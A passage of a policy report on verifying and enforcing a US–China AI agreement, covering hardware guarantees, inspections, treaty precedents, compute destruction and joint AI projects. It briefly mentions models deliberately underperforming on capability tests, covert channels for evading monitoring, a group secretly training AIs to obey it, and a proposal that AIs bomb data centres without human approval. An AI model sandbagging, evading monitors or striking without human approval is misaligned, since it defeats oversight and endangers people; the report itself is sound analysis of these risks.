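Petrie and colleagues are confident that engineers can build some version of this, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the same study, describes some of the difficulties. The guarantee processor would have to be fast enough to encrypt the chip's data as it flowed, contain a reliable clock and a source of random numbers, and survive a physical attack by someone who had already got through the enclosure. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

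In *AI 2027*, the AIs expect the scheme to work if each country helps design the devices, supervises their installation and regularly sends inspectors to look for tampering. Even then, the devices can enforce only rules that people have turned into technical tests. This is easy for a cap on operations, but a ban on models that are dangerously good at designing weapons requires a reliable way to measure that ability, and a model might deliberately do badly on the test.

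### When the device comes from a rival

Most of these methods require one country to install equipment in the other's most sensitive buildings. The host will worry that the verifier is using the equipment to steal secrets, and the verifier will worry that the host has tampered with it. If the host builds the equipment instead, the verifier has no reason to trust its readings.

China has already raised this objection to ordinary commercial chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or remote off switches. A deal that relied on Nvidia chips to report on their Chinese owners would require Beijing to accept openly something close to what it had complained about. Washington would be equally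 reluctant to rely on reports from Huawei's chips.

Publishing the design would not show that a chip can be trusted, because the chip might not match it. Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the distribution of the chemicals that control how its transistors conduct. The layout stayed the same, and the change would have been very hard to find even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that two rivals could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. One review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

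Cankaya therefore proposes that each country bring its own computers to the sealed room instead of relying on shared chips. Both sets of computers would receive the same data, and no verdict would leave the room until they agreed. Both sides would have to trust only simple parts without any logic, such as the optical splitters, which are glass fibres fused together. Inspectors could remove one at short notice and examine it in a laboratory.

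A dishonest device might still send secrets by varying the timing or colour of its light signals. To prevent this, the host would resend each outgoing message with its own equipment at a random time, while the verifier checked a copy to make sure the host hadn't changed the content. One small leak would remain, because a device could reveal one bit of information by deliberately causing a fault. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how many faults to allow.

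How much leakage is tolerable depends on the size of the secret. At a thousand bits a second, copying a model of a trillion bytes would take about 250 years, but a page of text describing a new algorithm would take less than a minute. Such leaks would matter less under Plan A's transparency rule, since companies would have to publish their algorithms anyway. Either government could refuse a less open deal because of this risk.

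### Asking the staff

People who work in a data centre may know about a violation that the sensors miss. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new hardware, and Baker and colleagues think governments could introduce them sooner than any other method. An interviewer might ask several employees what a cluster was doing on a certain day and look for contradictions in their accounts. Intelligence agencies could also use intercepted messages or human sources without the other side's permission.

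These methods may reveal little, because they depend on what people know and are willing to say. Baker and colleagues note that how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for years despite its size. An AI project that used AIs as its researchers would need far fewer people. Intelligence agencies also have trouble sharing their evidence with other countries without exposing how they got it.

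*AI 2027* suggests that advanced AI could make lie detectors reliable, which today's are not. Officials could then ask their counterparts whether they were breaking the treaty. The detector would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose a country uses one that is right 95% of the time to question 1,000 officials, five of whom know about a secret project. It would probably catch all or nearly all of the five, but it would also wrongly flag about 50 honest officials.

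The larger obstacle in *AI 2027* is political, because politicians don't want a lie detector that would limit their own ability to lie. Baker and colleagues warn that governments could also abuse the technology. A state could use a working lie detector to test its citizens' loyalty, so the device might do serious harm even while it kept the parties to a treaty honest.

### What weapons inspectors could see

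Earlier treaties show how much access rival governments have been willing to give. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy an entire class of 2,692 missiles. New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, bans chemical weapons but must allow the civilian chemical industry to operate.

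| Treaty | Inspections | What inspectors checked | What the host could keep hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | 20 a year per side at short notice, falling to 10; up to 30 inspectors living beside a missile factory | Missiles at declared bases, their destruction, and shipments leaving the factory | Most of the factory's interior |
| New START | 18 a year per side | The number of warheads on a missile that inspectors chose | The warheads themselves, under covers |
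| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 240 a year at industrial sites worldwide | Whether a plant's activities match its declaration | Information unrelated to the convention |

Inspectors under the INF Treaty faced a problem like the one in a data centre, where the same site can do permitted or forbidden work. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 missile and went on making the permitted SS-25, whose first stage looked much the same. American inspectors lived next to the plant for 13 years, watched its gates, and could X-ray missile containers to see which kind was inside. This worked because the two missiles had different dimensions. Permitted and forbidden software have no such physical difference, and an operator can switch between them in moments.

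New START inspections relied on random choice, as re-running samples does. An inspection team would arrive at a base and pick a missile, and the hosts would open its nose so the inspectors could count the covered warheads. American and Russian teams made 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Eighteen visits a year were useful because a country can't quickly move or rebuild a nuclear force. Cankaya, by contrast, expects automated systems to check millions of pieces of work in a data centre every day.

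The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best guide to protecting commercial secrets. It allows any member to demand a "challenge inspection" of another member's territory. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and limit the analysis of samples to checking whether listed chemicals are present. Cankaya's sealed room would likewise release only a verdict. But the convention also allows the host to log off its computers, which would make an inspection of an AI data centre worthless. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well the compromise would work in a serious dispute.

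Governments can practise verification before they sign an agreement. Britain held mock inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to learn whether it could prove compliance without exposing secrets. Tom Milton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, proposes doing the same in British data centres. He also wants AI companies and governments to test verification equipment together, as American and Soviet scientists did with equipment for measuring nuclear explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment.

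### How soon the equipment could be ready

Plan A estimates that the technology to monitor declared data centres would take one to two years to prepare, according to Astral Codex Ten. Estimates in other studies range from broadly similar to much more cautious, partly because the studies define "ready" differently.

The most encouraging study is *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford University. Even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, it finds that countries could verify many agreements without speculative advances, some with existing hardware and others after major investment. But it finds that detailed rules for mobile devices, such as AI-enabled weapons, face severe political obstacles, so the understanding on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit may be hard to verify. The UN advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025)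 also lists several things that inspectors could verify now or soon, including how much compute a country has, where it is, and how much of it goes to training.

Scher and Thiergart think verification is feasible, even at short notice, if governments allow intrusive inspections. But they judge that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research first. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identified, but they still expect that a determined state could get around the hardware methods until engineers have made substantial progress. A device may work within two years on a cooperative operator's premises but need much longer to withstand attacks by a rival's intelligence service.

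The projects under way in 2026 are small. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes Amodo's pilot, which combines network taps with re-running on a single rack of H200 chips. Milton, who runs Amodo, estimated in August that about 15 engineers in the world worked full-time on verification, and that total spending on the technology for international agreements had not reached £15 million. Milton was arguing for public funding of the field, which would benefit Amodo. But even if the true spending were several times higher, it would be tiny compared with the cost of a large data centre.

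Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project to address the shortage of hostile testing. The company is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers with 16 H100 chips at a government-funded research institute. The institute's experts will then try to defeat it. They will choose the attacks without showing Lucid the plan, and have agreed to publish the results even if the equipment fails. The project should take 18 months.

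Lucid says the result won't be good enough for a treaty, and nobody has worked out how to extend it to 100,000 chips. One of its goals is to estimate computing from power use to within 10%. In the data centre with 10,000 chips, an error of that size could hide the work of 1,000, so a verifier would also need other evidence.

Lucid also summarises a progress report in which Amodo graded the work that Plan A's scheme requires. Amodo found that the algorithms for re-running work had advanced well, but rated several other parts as behind schedule, including the security of the computers that do the re-running, the installation of taps and the physical protection of the site. Nobody had begun hostile testing of the re-running method. Software developers can make some progress without a data centre. *Fides*, an open-source project based on Plan A, simulates an operator who slips forbidden training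 steps into permitted work. In its model, a single check catches the operator about 46% of the time, and ten checks do so more than 99% of the time. But the simulation uses invented records of chip activity, and the parts that Amodo considers most delayed are largely physical.

On this evidence, one to two years looks optimistic for equipment that could withstand attack by a government. Lucid's test alone will take 18 months and cover 16 chips, whereas a deal would require monitoring many millions. More money could speed up the work, since so few people have worked on the problem. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that a consortium of government and industry build testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre, with research programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and at the National Science Foundation.

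If a crisis forced the two governments to sign a deal before the equipment was ready, they could still begin with inspectors, guards and interviews. They would probably have to make up for the missing technology by switching off more chips, as governments do at first in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*

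## Punishing violations, settling disputes and keeping the deal alive

Once monitoring shows that a rival has broken an AI deal, a government has to decide how to respond. No court or police force has authority over the United States and China, so any penalty has to come from the other side. A deal could also collapse without any cheating. Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours the example of a war over Taiwan that began for reasons unrelated to AI.

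Plan A would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous in one respect, because it lets the world's compute keep growing while holding back AI research. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that a country one year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away if the deal broke down in 2033. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, compares the extra chips to dry tinder in the path of a fire. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he used the AI Futures Project's own estimates to work out how much faster an "intelligence explosion", in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, would go after a collapse.

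| When the deal breaks down | World compute, relative to 2030 | Speed of an intelligence explosion, relative to 2030 | Duration, if it would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | About 14 hours |

The table assumes that every tenfold increase in compute makes the process five times faster. Nobody has been able to test that rule over such a large range. But even if the last figure is too short by a factor of ten, the explosion would take less than a week.

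### Destroying the new chips

Plan A's remedy is mutually assured compute destruction, which would return each side to roughly the compute it had before the deal. Kokotajlo described two ways to make the newer chips easy for a rival to destroy, and would use both.

One is a kill switch. Every new American chip would need a regular coded message from China to keep working, and every new Chinese chip would need one from the US. Either country could shut down the other's new data centres by withholding the codes. China would have to accept this even though it has already complained about an alleged off switch in Nvidia's chips.

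The other method is to build the new data centres within easy reach of the rival's army. The US might build in Mongolia, on China's border, and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, troops would move in to seize the sites, and the staff would presumably destroy the chips before they could be captured. Kokotajlo thinks this is much less likely to start a world war than Chinese missile strikes on data centres in Northern Virginia, near Washington.

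He recommends both methods partly because people disagree about which is politically harder. Some doubt that Americans would put their data centres in Mongolia. Others expect politicians to distrust an electronic switch that somebody might hack, and to prefer something soldiers can blow up.

The host countries might refuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if China chose Canada because it would be an easy target for the US. Mowshowitz doesn't think persuading hosts is especially hard if they are paid enough. Kokotajlo would pick another country if Canada said no, and expects many to volunteer because hosting would give them influence over AI. However, a host could destroy the data centres on its soil, or threaten to. Friedman complains that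 the plan treats these countries as convenient locations when they have interests of their own.

The arrangement also becomes harder to manage as more countries catch up. In Plan A, countries other than the US and China have 45% of the world's compute by 2040. Davidson asks where Europe's data centres would go. If some were within reach of the US and others within reach of China, the US couldn't destroy all of them without Chinese help, and it couldn't stop China and Europe from racing together.

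Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says in comments that Mowshowitz quotes that the blunt design would let any of two to five powers start a global "compute winter". He prefers this to a system that would let those powers exempt themselves and cut off only the people they regard as enemies.

### Sabotage without a treaty

Rivals can threaten each other's AI projects without any agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe one such threat, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back.

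Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think MAIM could be stable if states worked to maintain it. They want rivals to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let each other see what happens inside. With those additions, MAIM looks much like Plan A, and Mowshowitz describes compute destruction as a version of MAIM.

The main practical difference is that under Plan A each country gives the other the means of destruction beforehand, whereas a saboteur has to break into a data centre that its owner is trying to protect, and may not know whether the attack worked. Mowshowitz warned in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that MAIM relies on various assumptions. An obvious one is that rivals will notice a dangerous project in time, which Plan A's monitoring would make more likely.

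Sabotage does have the advantage that it can be small. A cyberattack might spoil one training run, whereas Plan A's penalty would destroy all the compute built since the deal began. Governments would find a small attack easier to order, so the threat of one is more believable. Kokotajlo, however, wants destroying chips to be painful enough to remain a last resort, because he fears that countries would otherwise do it over a tariff.

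### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Davidson doubts that a government would actually destroy a cheating rival's data centres, and he thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading. The US doesn't launch a nuclear attack on Russia because Russia would launch one back. Under Plan A, the same fear of retaliation would discourage the US from punishing China for cheating, because if the US destroyed China's data centres, China would destroy America's.

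The penalty would also have to go well beyond data centres. A country that cheated but kept its chip factories and robots could quickly rebuild, so Plan A confines both to special economic zones that the other side can destroy. Davidson argues that by the mid-2030s, carrying out this threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. He notes that Nvidia alone got export controls on its chips lifted, and expects far stronger lobbying against this arrangement.

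Suppose a government rates being overpowered or killed by a rival's superintelligence as a loss of 100, and the destruction of its own AI economy as a loss of 10 in the deal's early years and 40 later. If destroying the rival's chips would remove the danger completely, doing so is worth the loss of its own AI economy when the chance of disaster exceeds 10% in the early years and 40% later. If the rival has already copied its best model to a safe place, and destroying the chips would remove only half the danger, these thresholds double to 20% and 80%. The threat to destroy the chips therefore becomes less believable over the same years in which a race becomes faster.

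Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge and would rise, and says the plan should work this way because countries should destroy compute only to stop something worse. He also accepts that the threat might fail, and gave 80,000 Hours an example. After several years of the deal, a new American president who favours AI takes office. Researchers have made real progress on alignment, and American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other countries have doubts, but they think things will probably be fine and don't want to ruin their economies over a danger that may not be real. The US goes ahead, expecting them not to carry out the threat.

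He argues that even this would be better than the present course, because the world would have had several more years to study the problem and the other countries would have judged the risk fairly low. But those countries could be wrong, and Kokotajlo says his greatest worry about the plan is that regulators will approve something very dangerous.

The threat might still deter some cheating even if few people expected a government to carry it out. A leader who saw a one-in-four chance of losing most of the economy would take that risk only for a very large prize, but superintelligence could be one.

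Davidson suggests that, as the stock of compute grows, highly reliable AIs should bomb data centres without human approval whenever they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but it would conflict with the human role in military decisions that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit.

### Recognising a violation

A nuclear attack is easier to recognise than a dangerous training run. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Russia and the US both have radar stations that would detect incoming missiles, and each knows that the other has them. With AI, the warning would come from experts who disagree among themselves. More study might not settle their disagreement because, as Scher and colleagues note, nobody can say with certainty how an AI would behave in situations unlike its training.

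Nuclear warnings haven't always been clear either. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Ground radar could have shown within minutes whether missiles were coming, whereas an argument about whether a new training method is safe might last until the method had already caused harm.

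Some violations of an AI deal would be much easier to recognise than others. If a country expelled inspectors, cut the monitoring cables or ran an undeclared data centre, the other side wouldn't need experts to interpret the act. A treaty could reserve destruction for a short list of such acts and leave disputes about research to diplomats. Even then, the parties would need time to distinguish sabotage from a broken sensor.

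They might not have much time. Kokotajlo proposes publishing research activity as it happens. If auditors came once a month, a company could misbehave as soon as they left. Live logs would let anyone raise the alarm, including rival companies, which have strong reason to look for violations. Davidson worries that a government planning to cheat would first use millions of AIs to search for flaws in the monitoring. He wants developers everywhere to train their AIs to refuse this work, but admits that the people who strengthen the monitoring have to study its flaws too.

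A false alarm could do great harm. Friedman argues that, unlike nuclear forces designed to survive a first strike, data centres placed where a rival can destroy them would create pressure to "use it or lose it". The pressure to strike first may be weaker than he suggests, because a country that lost its data centres could still withhold codes or send troops. But a government that expected to lose its chips within days might use them for a last sprint towards superintelligence, which the threat of destruction is supposed to prevent.

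### The side that would lose less

The mechanism could also tempt a country to destroy chips when nobody had cheated. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a scenario in which China's economy depends less on AI than America's, so China might destroy everyone's compute to come out ahead. If American output were 100 and Chinese output 80, and the destruction reduced them by 60% and 40% respectively, the US would be left with 40 and China with 48.

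Plan A's figures for compute suggest the opposite. According to Davidson, the US would have 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%. Each would also keep some chips in "cold storage", out of the other's reach, matching the amount it had before the deal. The US would own 80% of the stored chips and China 8%. Mutual destruction would therefore increase America's compute lead over China from less than 2:1 to 10:1.

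In this illustration, China would have the larger economy but would be far behind in any new AI race. To gain from destruction, it would have to use its economic strength before the US could use its stored chips. An American president who wanted to restart the race from a commanding position might be more tempted than China to trigger the destruction. According to the critique, Beijing could also fear that an unstable American president might trigger the mechanism for no good reason. Cold storage would give China more reason for that fear.

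### Deciding what is forbidden

The scenario's example of a dispute comes in 2031, when a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning, which would let an AI keep learning from small amounts of data while it works. Because research is public, companies and non-profits around the world soon notice. The technique could be very valuable, but developers at that point argue that a model is safe by testing it before release, and a model that kept learning could gain new abilities afterwards. The technique would also be very useful to any secret project.

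Chinese regulators think the work is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the US president, who calls Xi: "They bargain and threaten. They yell at each other." Xi finally agrees to a ban if the US adopts one too, and leaves the details to the regulators. More generally, the scenario expects countries to ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, with each country's opinion "weighted by bargaining clout".

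*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is hardly an agreement. Countries sign treaties to narrow what they will have to fight over later. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, is supposed to produce different results than a contest of strength would. The critique asks whether Plan A amounts to a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" and argues that there is little reason to expect the strongest countries to make the wisest decisions about AI.

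Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better one if somebody proposed it. He thinks research transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise a response to each dispute. He also told 80,000 Hours that the US probably wouldn't destroy China's compute over continual learning, but would use ordinary pressure such as tariffs, export controls or leaving China out of the next Olympics. The more frightening a project seemed, the harder other countries would push to stop it.

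This answers the objection that leaders would have no options between a phone call and catastrophe, but it doesn't help much when each side suspects the other's safety concerns are an excuse to hold back a competitor.

MIRI's draft treaty has a more definite procedure. Under *Article IV*, a country that discovers a training run above the treaty's limits must halt and report it, and the run can resume only if an international agency approves. The agency's Executive Council can exempt some activities, such as safety tests and medical technology, by a two-thirds vote. Under these rules, the outcome of a dispute over continual learning would depend first on the size of the experiment and perhaps later on a vote. But a new way of learning might be dangerous even in a small experiment, and neither superpower would want to be outvoted on a matter of survival. The critique suggests that Plan A has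 no voting rule because any rule acceptable to Washington would be unacceptable to Beijing.

The two countries could avoid this by agreeing in advance on a list of risky kinds of research, each banned until both gave permission. They wouldn't need a third country to break a tie, and the result in 2031 would be about the same, without the argument. But either side could block useful research for commercial reasons.

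The Iran nuclear agreement of 2015 used a default to solve a similar problem. If one of the other parties formally complained that Iran was seriously breaking the agreement, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China couldn't protect Iran from the penalty. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, seven years after the agreement began to fail, and the sanctions returned that September.

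### How three nuclear agreements ended

The Iran agreement took effect in January 2016 and limited the country's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump withdrew the US in May 2018 anyway, complaining that important limits would expire and that the agreement ignored Iran's missiles. Iran began exceeding the limits about a year later.

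The INF Treaty lasted much longer, from 1988 to 2019. The two sides completed its main task, destroying the missiles it banned, in 1991. In 2014 the US publicly accused Russia of testing a new cruise missile that violated the treaty. Russia denied it, and they argued for five years. In January 2019 Russia displayed a missile and said its range was 480 kilometres, just below the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold. Nobody could confirm the range by looking at a parked missile, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The US withdrew that August, having also complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles.

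The pandemic interrupted New START's inspections in March 2020, nine years after the treaty took effect, and they never resumed. In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspectors back in, saying Western sanctions made it hard for its own inspectors to reach the US. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 over American support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits on warheads. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used, and it expired in February 2026.

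Plan A would need to last about 11 years, from 2029 to 2040. The INF Treaty lasted much longer than that, and New START reached 12 years before Russia suspended it, but the US left the Iran agreement after little more than two. Based on New START, its predecessor START and the Iran agreement, Astral Codex Ten concludes that the US and China should aim to get what they want from a deal within a decade or two.

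Three cases are too few to give a failure rate, but only one of them, the INF Treaty, ended mainly over an alleged violation. The US left the Iran agreement because of a change of president, even though the inspections were working, and Russia stopped participating in New START because of a war that had nothing to do with counting warheads. Better monitoring wouldn't have saved either agreement. Plan A would face the same political risks, since no American president could stay in office from 2029 to 2040.

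The estimated 48% chance that the deal will collapse or be seriously damaged within ten years seems reasonable given this record. If the risk is constant, that is about 6% a year, which gives the deal roughly even odds of reaching 2040 intact. The LessWrong post *Plan A by AI 2040* expresses the hope that the risk would fall over time, as better lie detectors and AI enforcement made it easier for a rising power to prove that it would keep its promises. A late breakdown would then be less likely than an early one, but by Davidson's figures it would be far more dangerous.

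An AI deal would also leave less time to react if a country quit. A country could leave New START with three months' notice and the INF Treaty with six, which was long enough because building missiles takes years. In 2033, a country that resumed racing on the day it gave notice might finish the race within two weeks. Friedman recommends a withdrawal period for AI deals as well, but this would help only if the inspectors and kill switches stayed in place until it ended. The two sides also couldn't tolerate a gap in inspections like the one under New START, which lasted almost three years before Russia suspended the treaty.

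### Limiting the damage from a breakdown

If a deal has only even odds of surviving, how dangerous the world would be after it collapsed matters a lot. Davidson therefore leans towards limiting chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, so if the deal failed, countries would have to build more compute before they could race at full speed.

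Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative and says he would be very happy with it. He still prefers Plan A, partly because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that existing safety methods are more likely to fail on new kinds of AI than on larger versions of familiar ones. Plentiful compute would also let developers use safer but less efficient designs, such as models that reason in text people can read. If a safe design needed ten times as much compute, they could wait a year or two for the supply to grow. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, similarly argues that the amount of safety work and the ability to use safer but less efficient designs matter more than the length of the slowdown.

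Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, and he concedes that algorithms would leak to secret projects more easily than chips would. His best argument is that governments that began by limiting chips could build more later if they needed to, but if they built first, they would struggle to persuade anyone to dismantle data centres worth trillions of dollars. The case for building first depends on governments being willing to destroy those data centres in a crisis, which none has yet had to show.

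## Joint projects and international agencies

Plan A leaves rival companies in control of AI and relies on threats to hold their governments to a deal. The US and China could instead do their most dangerous research in a single institution, or ask an outside body to inspect that research. Diplomats in AI 2027 consider both ideas in December 2027, but the scenario gives each only a sentence and doesn't explain who would own the models or how two hostile governments would make decisions together.

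The names the diplomats use, "CERN for AI", "Intelsat for AGI" and "IAEA for AI", suggest some answers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially any job a human can.) The table shows how each institution might work if it closely copied its namesake, with Plan A's consortium of states for comparison.

| Institution | Who owns the models | Who decides | What members share | What it adds to a bilateral deal |
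|---|---|---|---|---|
| "CERN for AI" | The joint laboratory | Member states, with one vote each | Costs, staff and all results | Neither side keeps a frontier project of its own |
| "Intelsat for AGI" | The joint organisation | Member states, with votes in proportion to their stakes | Costs, profits and technical information | A single project, with a way to settle disagreements |
| "IAEA for AI" | Companies or governments, as now | A board of states | Inspection findings and safety standards | Neutral inspectors who can also visit other countries |
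| Plan A's consortium | Companies, as now | Governments, by bargaining | Almost all research, but not the weights | Anyone can check the research |

### The case for one project

Under a bilateral deal, each side keeps its own chips, researchers and half-finished models, and inspectors must judge whether a permitted experiment is a step towards a forbidden one. A joint project would make violations easier to recognise, because if it alone were allowed to train frontier models, any large training run elsewhere would break the deal, whatever its purpose. Neither country would have a national project ready to restart the race, although each would have staff who had learned the joint project's methods.

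Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that a monopoly would let developers slow down at the most dangerous points, when a pause of even a few months could be very valuable. Developers could also protect the model weights more easily. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites the research organisation RAND's finding that companies may need government help to stop determined states from stealing their weights.

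Hastings-Woodhouse studied a project run by the US government alone, without taking a position on whether it was a good idea. But a joint project could use some of the same safeguards, such as a board of technical experts with the legal power to block a training run, and a way for staff to raise objections anonymously. It could also copy the American system for urgent intelligence warnings, which in its first year cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Under Plan A, though, a similar warning might only start an argument between Washington and Beijing.

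### CERN and open science

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to do particle physics on a scale few of them could afford alone. Its convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. Members pay according to their national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. CERN worked with Soviet physicists during the Cold War, although it ended most of its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine.

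CERN is good evidence that governments can run an expensive scientific project together for decades, but discoveries in particle physics don't give one country power over a rival, whereas advanced AI might. If a joint AI laboratory published a dangerous model, every government and terrorist group could use it, but keeping the model secret would remove the openness that makes CERN easy for rivals to join. If the US and China were the only members and had equal votes, either could block every decision.

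Some proposals for a CERN for AI centre on countries other than the United States and China. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends one for Europe, which would work with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of mid-sized economies. It expected American companies to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and China nearly $100 billion, sums that no mid-sized economy could match alone. A partnership could give these countries more influence over a settlement, but it might also add a third competitor to the race.

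### Intelsat and American control

Communications satellites resemble AI more closely than particle accelerators do, because they had both commercial and strategic value. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the US chose to build a global satellite network with other countries in the 1960s, though it could have built one alone. The US wanted a victory in the space race and influence in developing countries that might otherwise turn to communism. It founded Intelsat in 1964 with Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries. An American company managed the network, and contractors built the satellites. By 1969 Intelsat covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

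Members' votes depended on how much they used the system. The US started with 60.1%, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5% however many countries joined. For important decisions, it also needed the support of allies with another 12.5%, including some Europeans. If members could not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, this requirement fell to 8.5%, the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. European members could therefore delay the US but not block it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The US had promised to renegotiate these generous terms, and a new agreement capped its share at 40% from 1973.

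MacAskill adapts these rules to AI. His project would have nine founding countries: the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, and ban frontier training anywhere else on their territory.

The US would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Deploying a model, releasing its weights or changing its intended goals would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights and have access to a kill switch for the project's data centres. Half of the data centres would be in the US, and MacAskill wants to stop a US government from seizing them once they contain an AGI.

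Intelsat's early history is a much better precedent for a US-led coalition than for a merger of two rivals. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he assumes the US would refuse to include it. China could buy some of the 23% of shares reserved for later members, but even if it bought them all, it could not block a major decision by itself.

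Intersputnik remained small and did the US little harm, but a Chinese AI project outside the coalition would keep the race going. MacAskill hopes the coalition can prevent this by offering countries that stop training frontier models cheap access to AI, a share of the profits and a promise to respect their sovereignty. It would cut other countries off from trade in AI.

### Power in one place

A successful joint project might become too powerful for its members to control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government. MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies would be less likely than a single country to become a dictatorship, because its members would fear one another and insist on checks. He tentatively favours an international project, but worries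 that it could concentrate power and make worse decisions than well-regulated private companies.

After American companies merge in AI 2027, a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials oversees the country's most advanced AIs, and a few members fantasise about taking over the world. A small group could secretly train the AIs to obey it while appearing loyal to everyone else. To prevent such plots, the committee lets every member read the others' conversations with the AIs, but this does not protect the public if the members act together.

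In the scenario, centralising work in a single project helps DeepCent reach a high level of security quickly. But one successful attack could do more damage, so the company has to add internal checks that slow it down.

If a joint project relied on one model for its research, as OpenBrain relies on Agent-4, every copy would share any hidden flaw in the model's alignment. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would have AIs from different companies and countries watch one another. This is an advantage of keeping several projects, but a smaller one if they all use the same published algorithms, because their models might then fail in the same way.

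### An agency of inspectors

An international agency could check AI projects without owning any models. The agency proposed in AI 2027 would monitor the models' alignment and "dual-use potential", meaning their usefulness for both peaceful and military purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does similar work with nuclear material. Countries declare what they have, inspectors measure it, and seals and cameras help detect tampering between visits. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council but can't punish anyone itself.

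Both parts of this system have failed at times. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The agency then gained broader powers to look for undeclared activity. In North Korea, inspectors found discrepancies in the government's account of its plutonium in 1992, but the country still tested a bomb in 2006.

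The IAEA is a poor precedent for inspecting superpowers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to let the agency check all their nuclear material, whereas the US and China choose which civilian sites to open. An AI agency would need access to both countries' leading projects. If it reported either country to the Security Council, that country could veto any response. The INF Treaty and New START, under which rivals inspected each other, are better models for the inspection part of a deal.

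An agency would be more useful for checking countries other than the US and China. Once the two had agreed on limits, neither would want a third country to exceed them, and other governments might prefer neutral inspectors to American or Chinese ones. The agency could also keep working when US–China relations were bad. MIRI's draft treaty includes such a body.

AI inspectors would find it harder than nuclear inspectors to judge what is dangerous. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, a figure that depends mostly on physics. But the compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling, and no instrument can measure a model's alignment.

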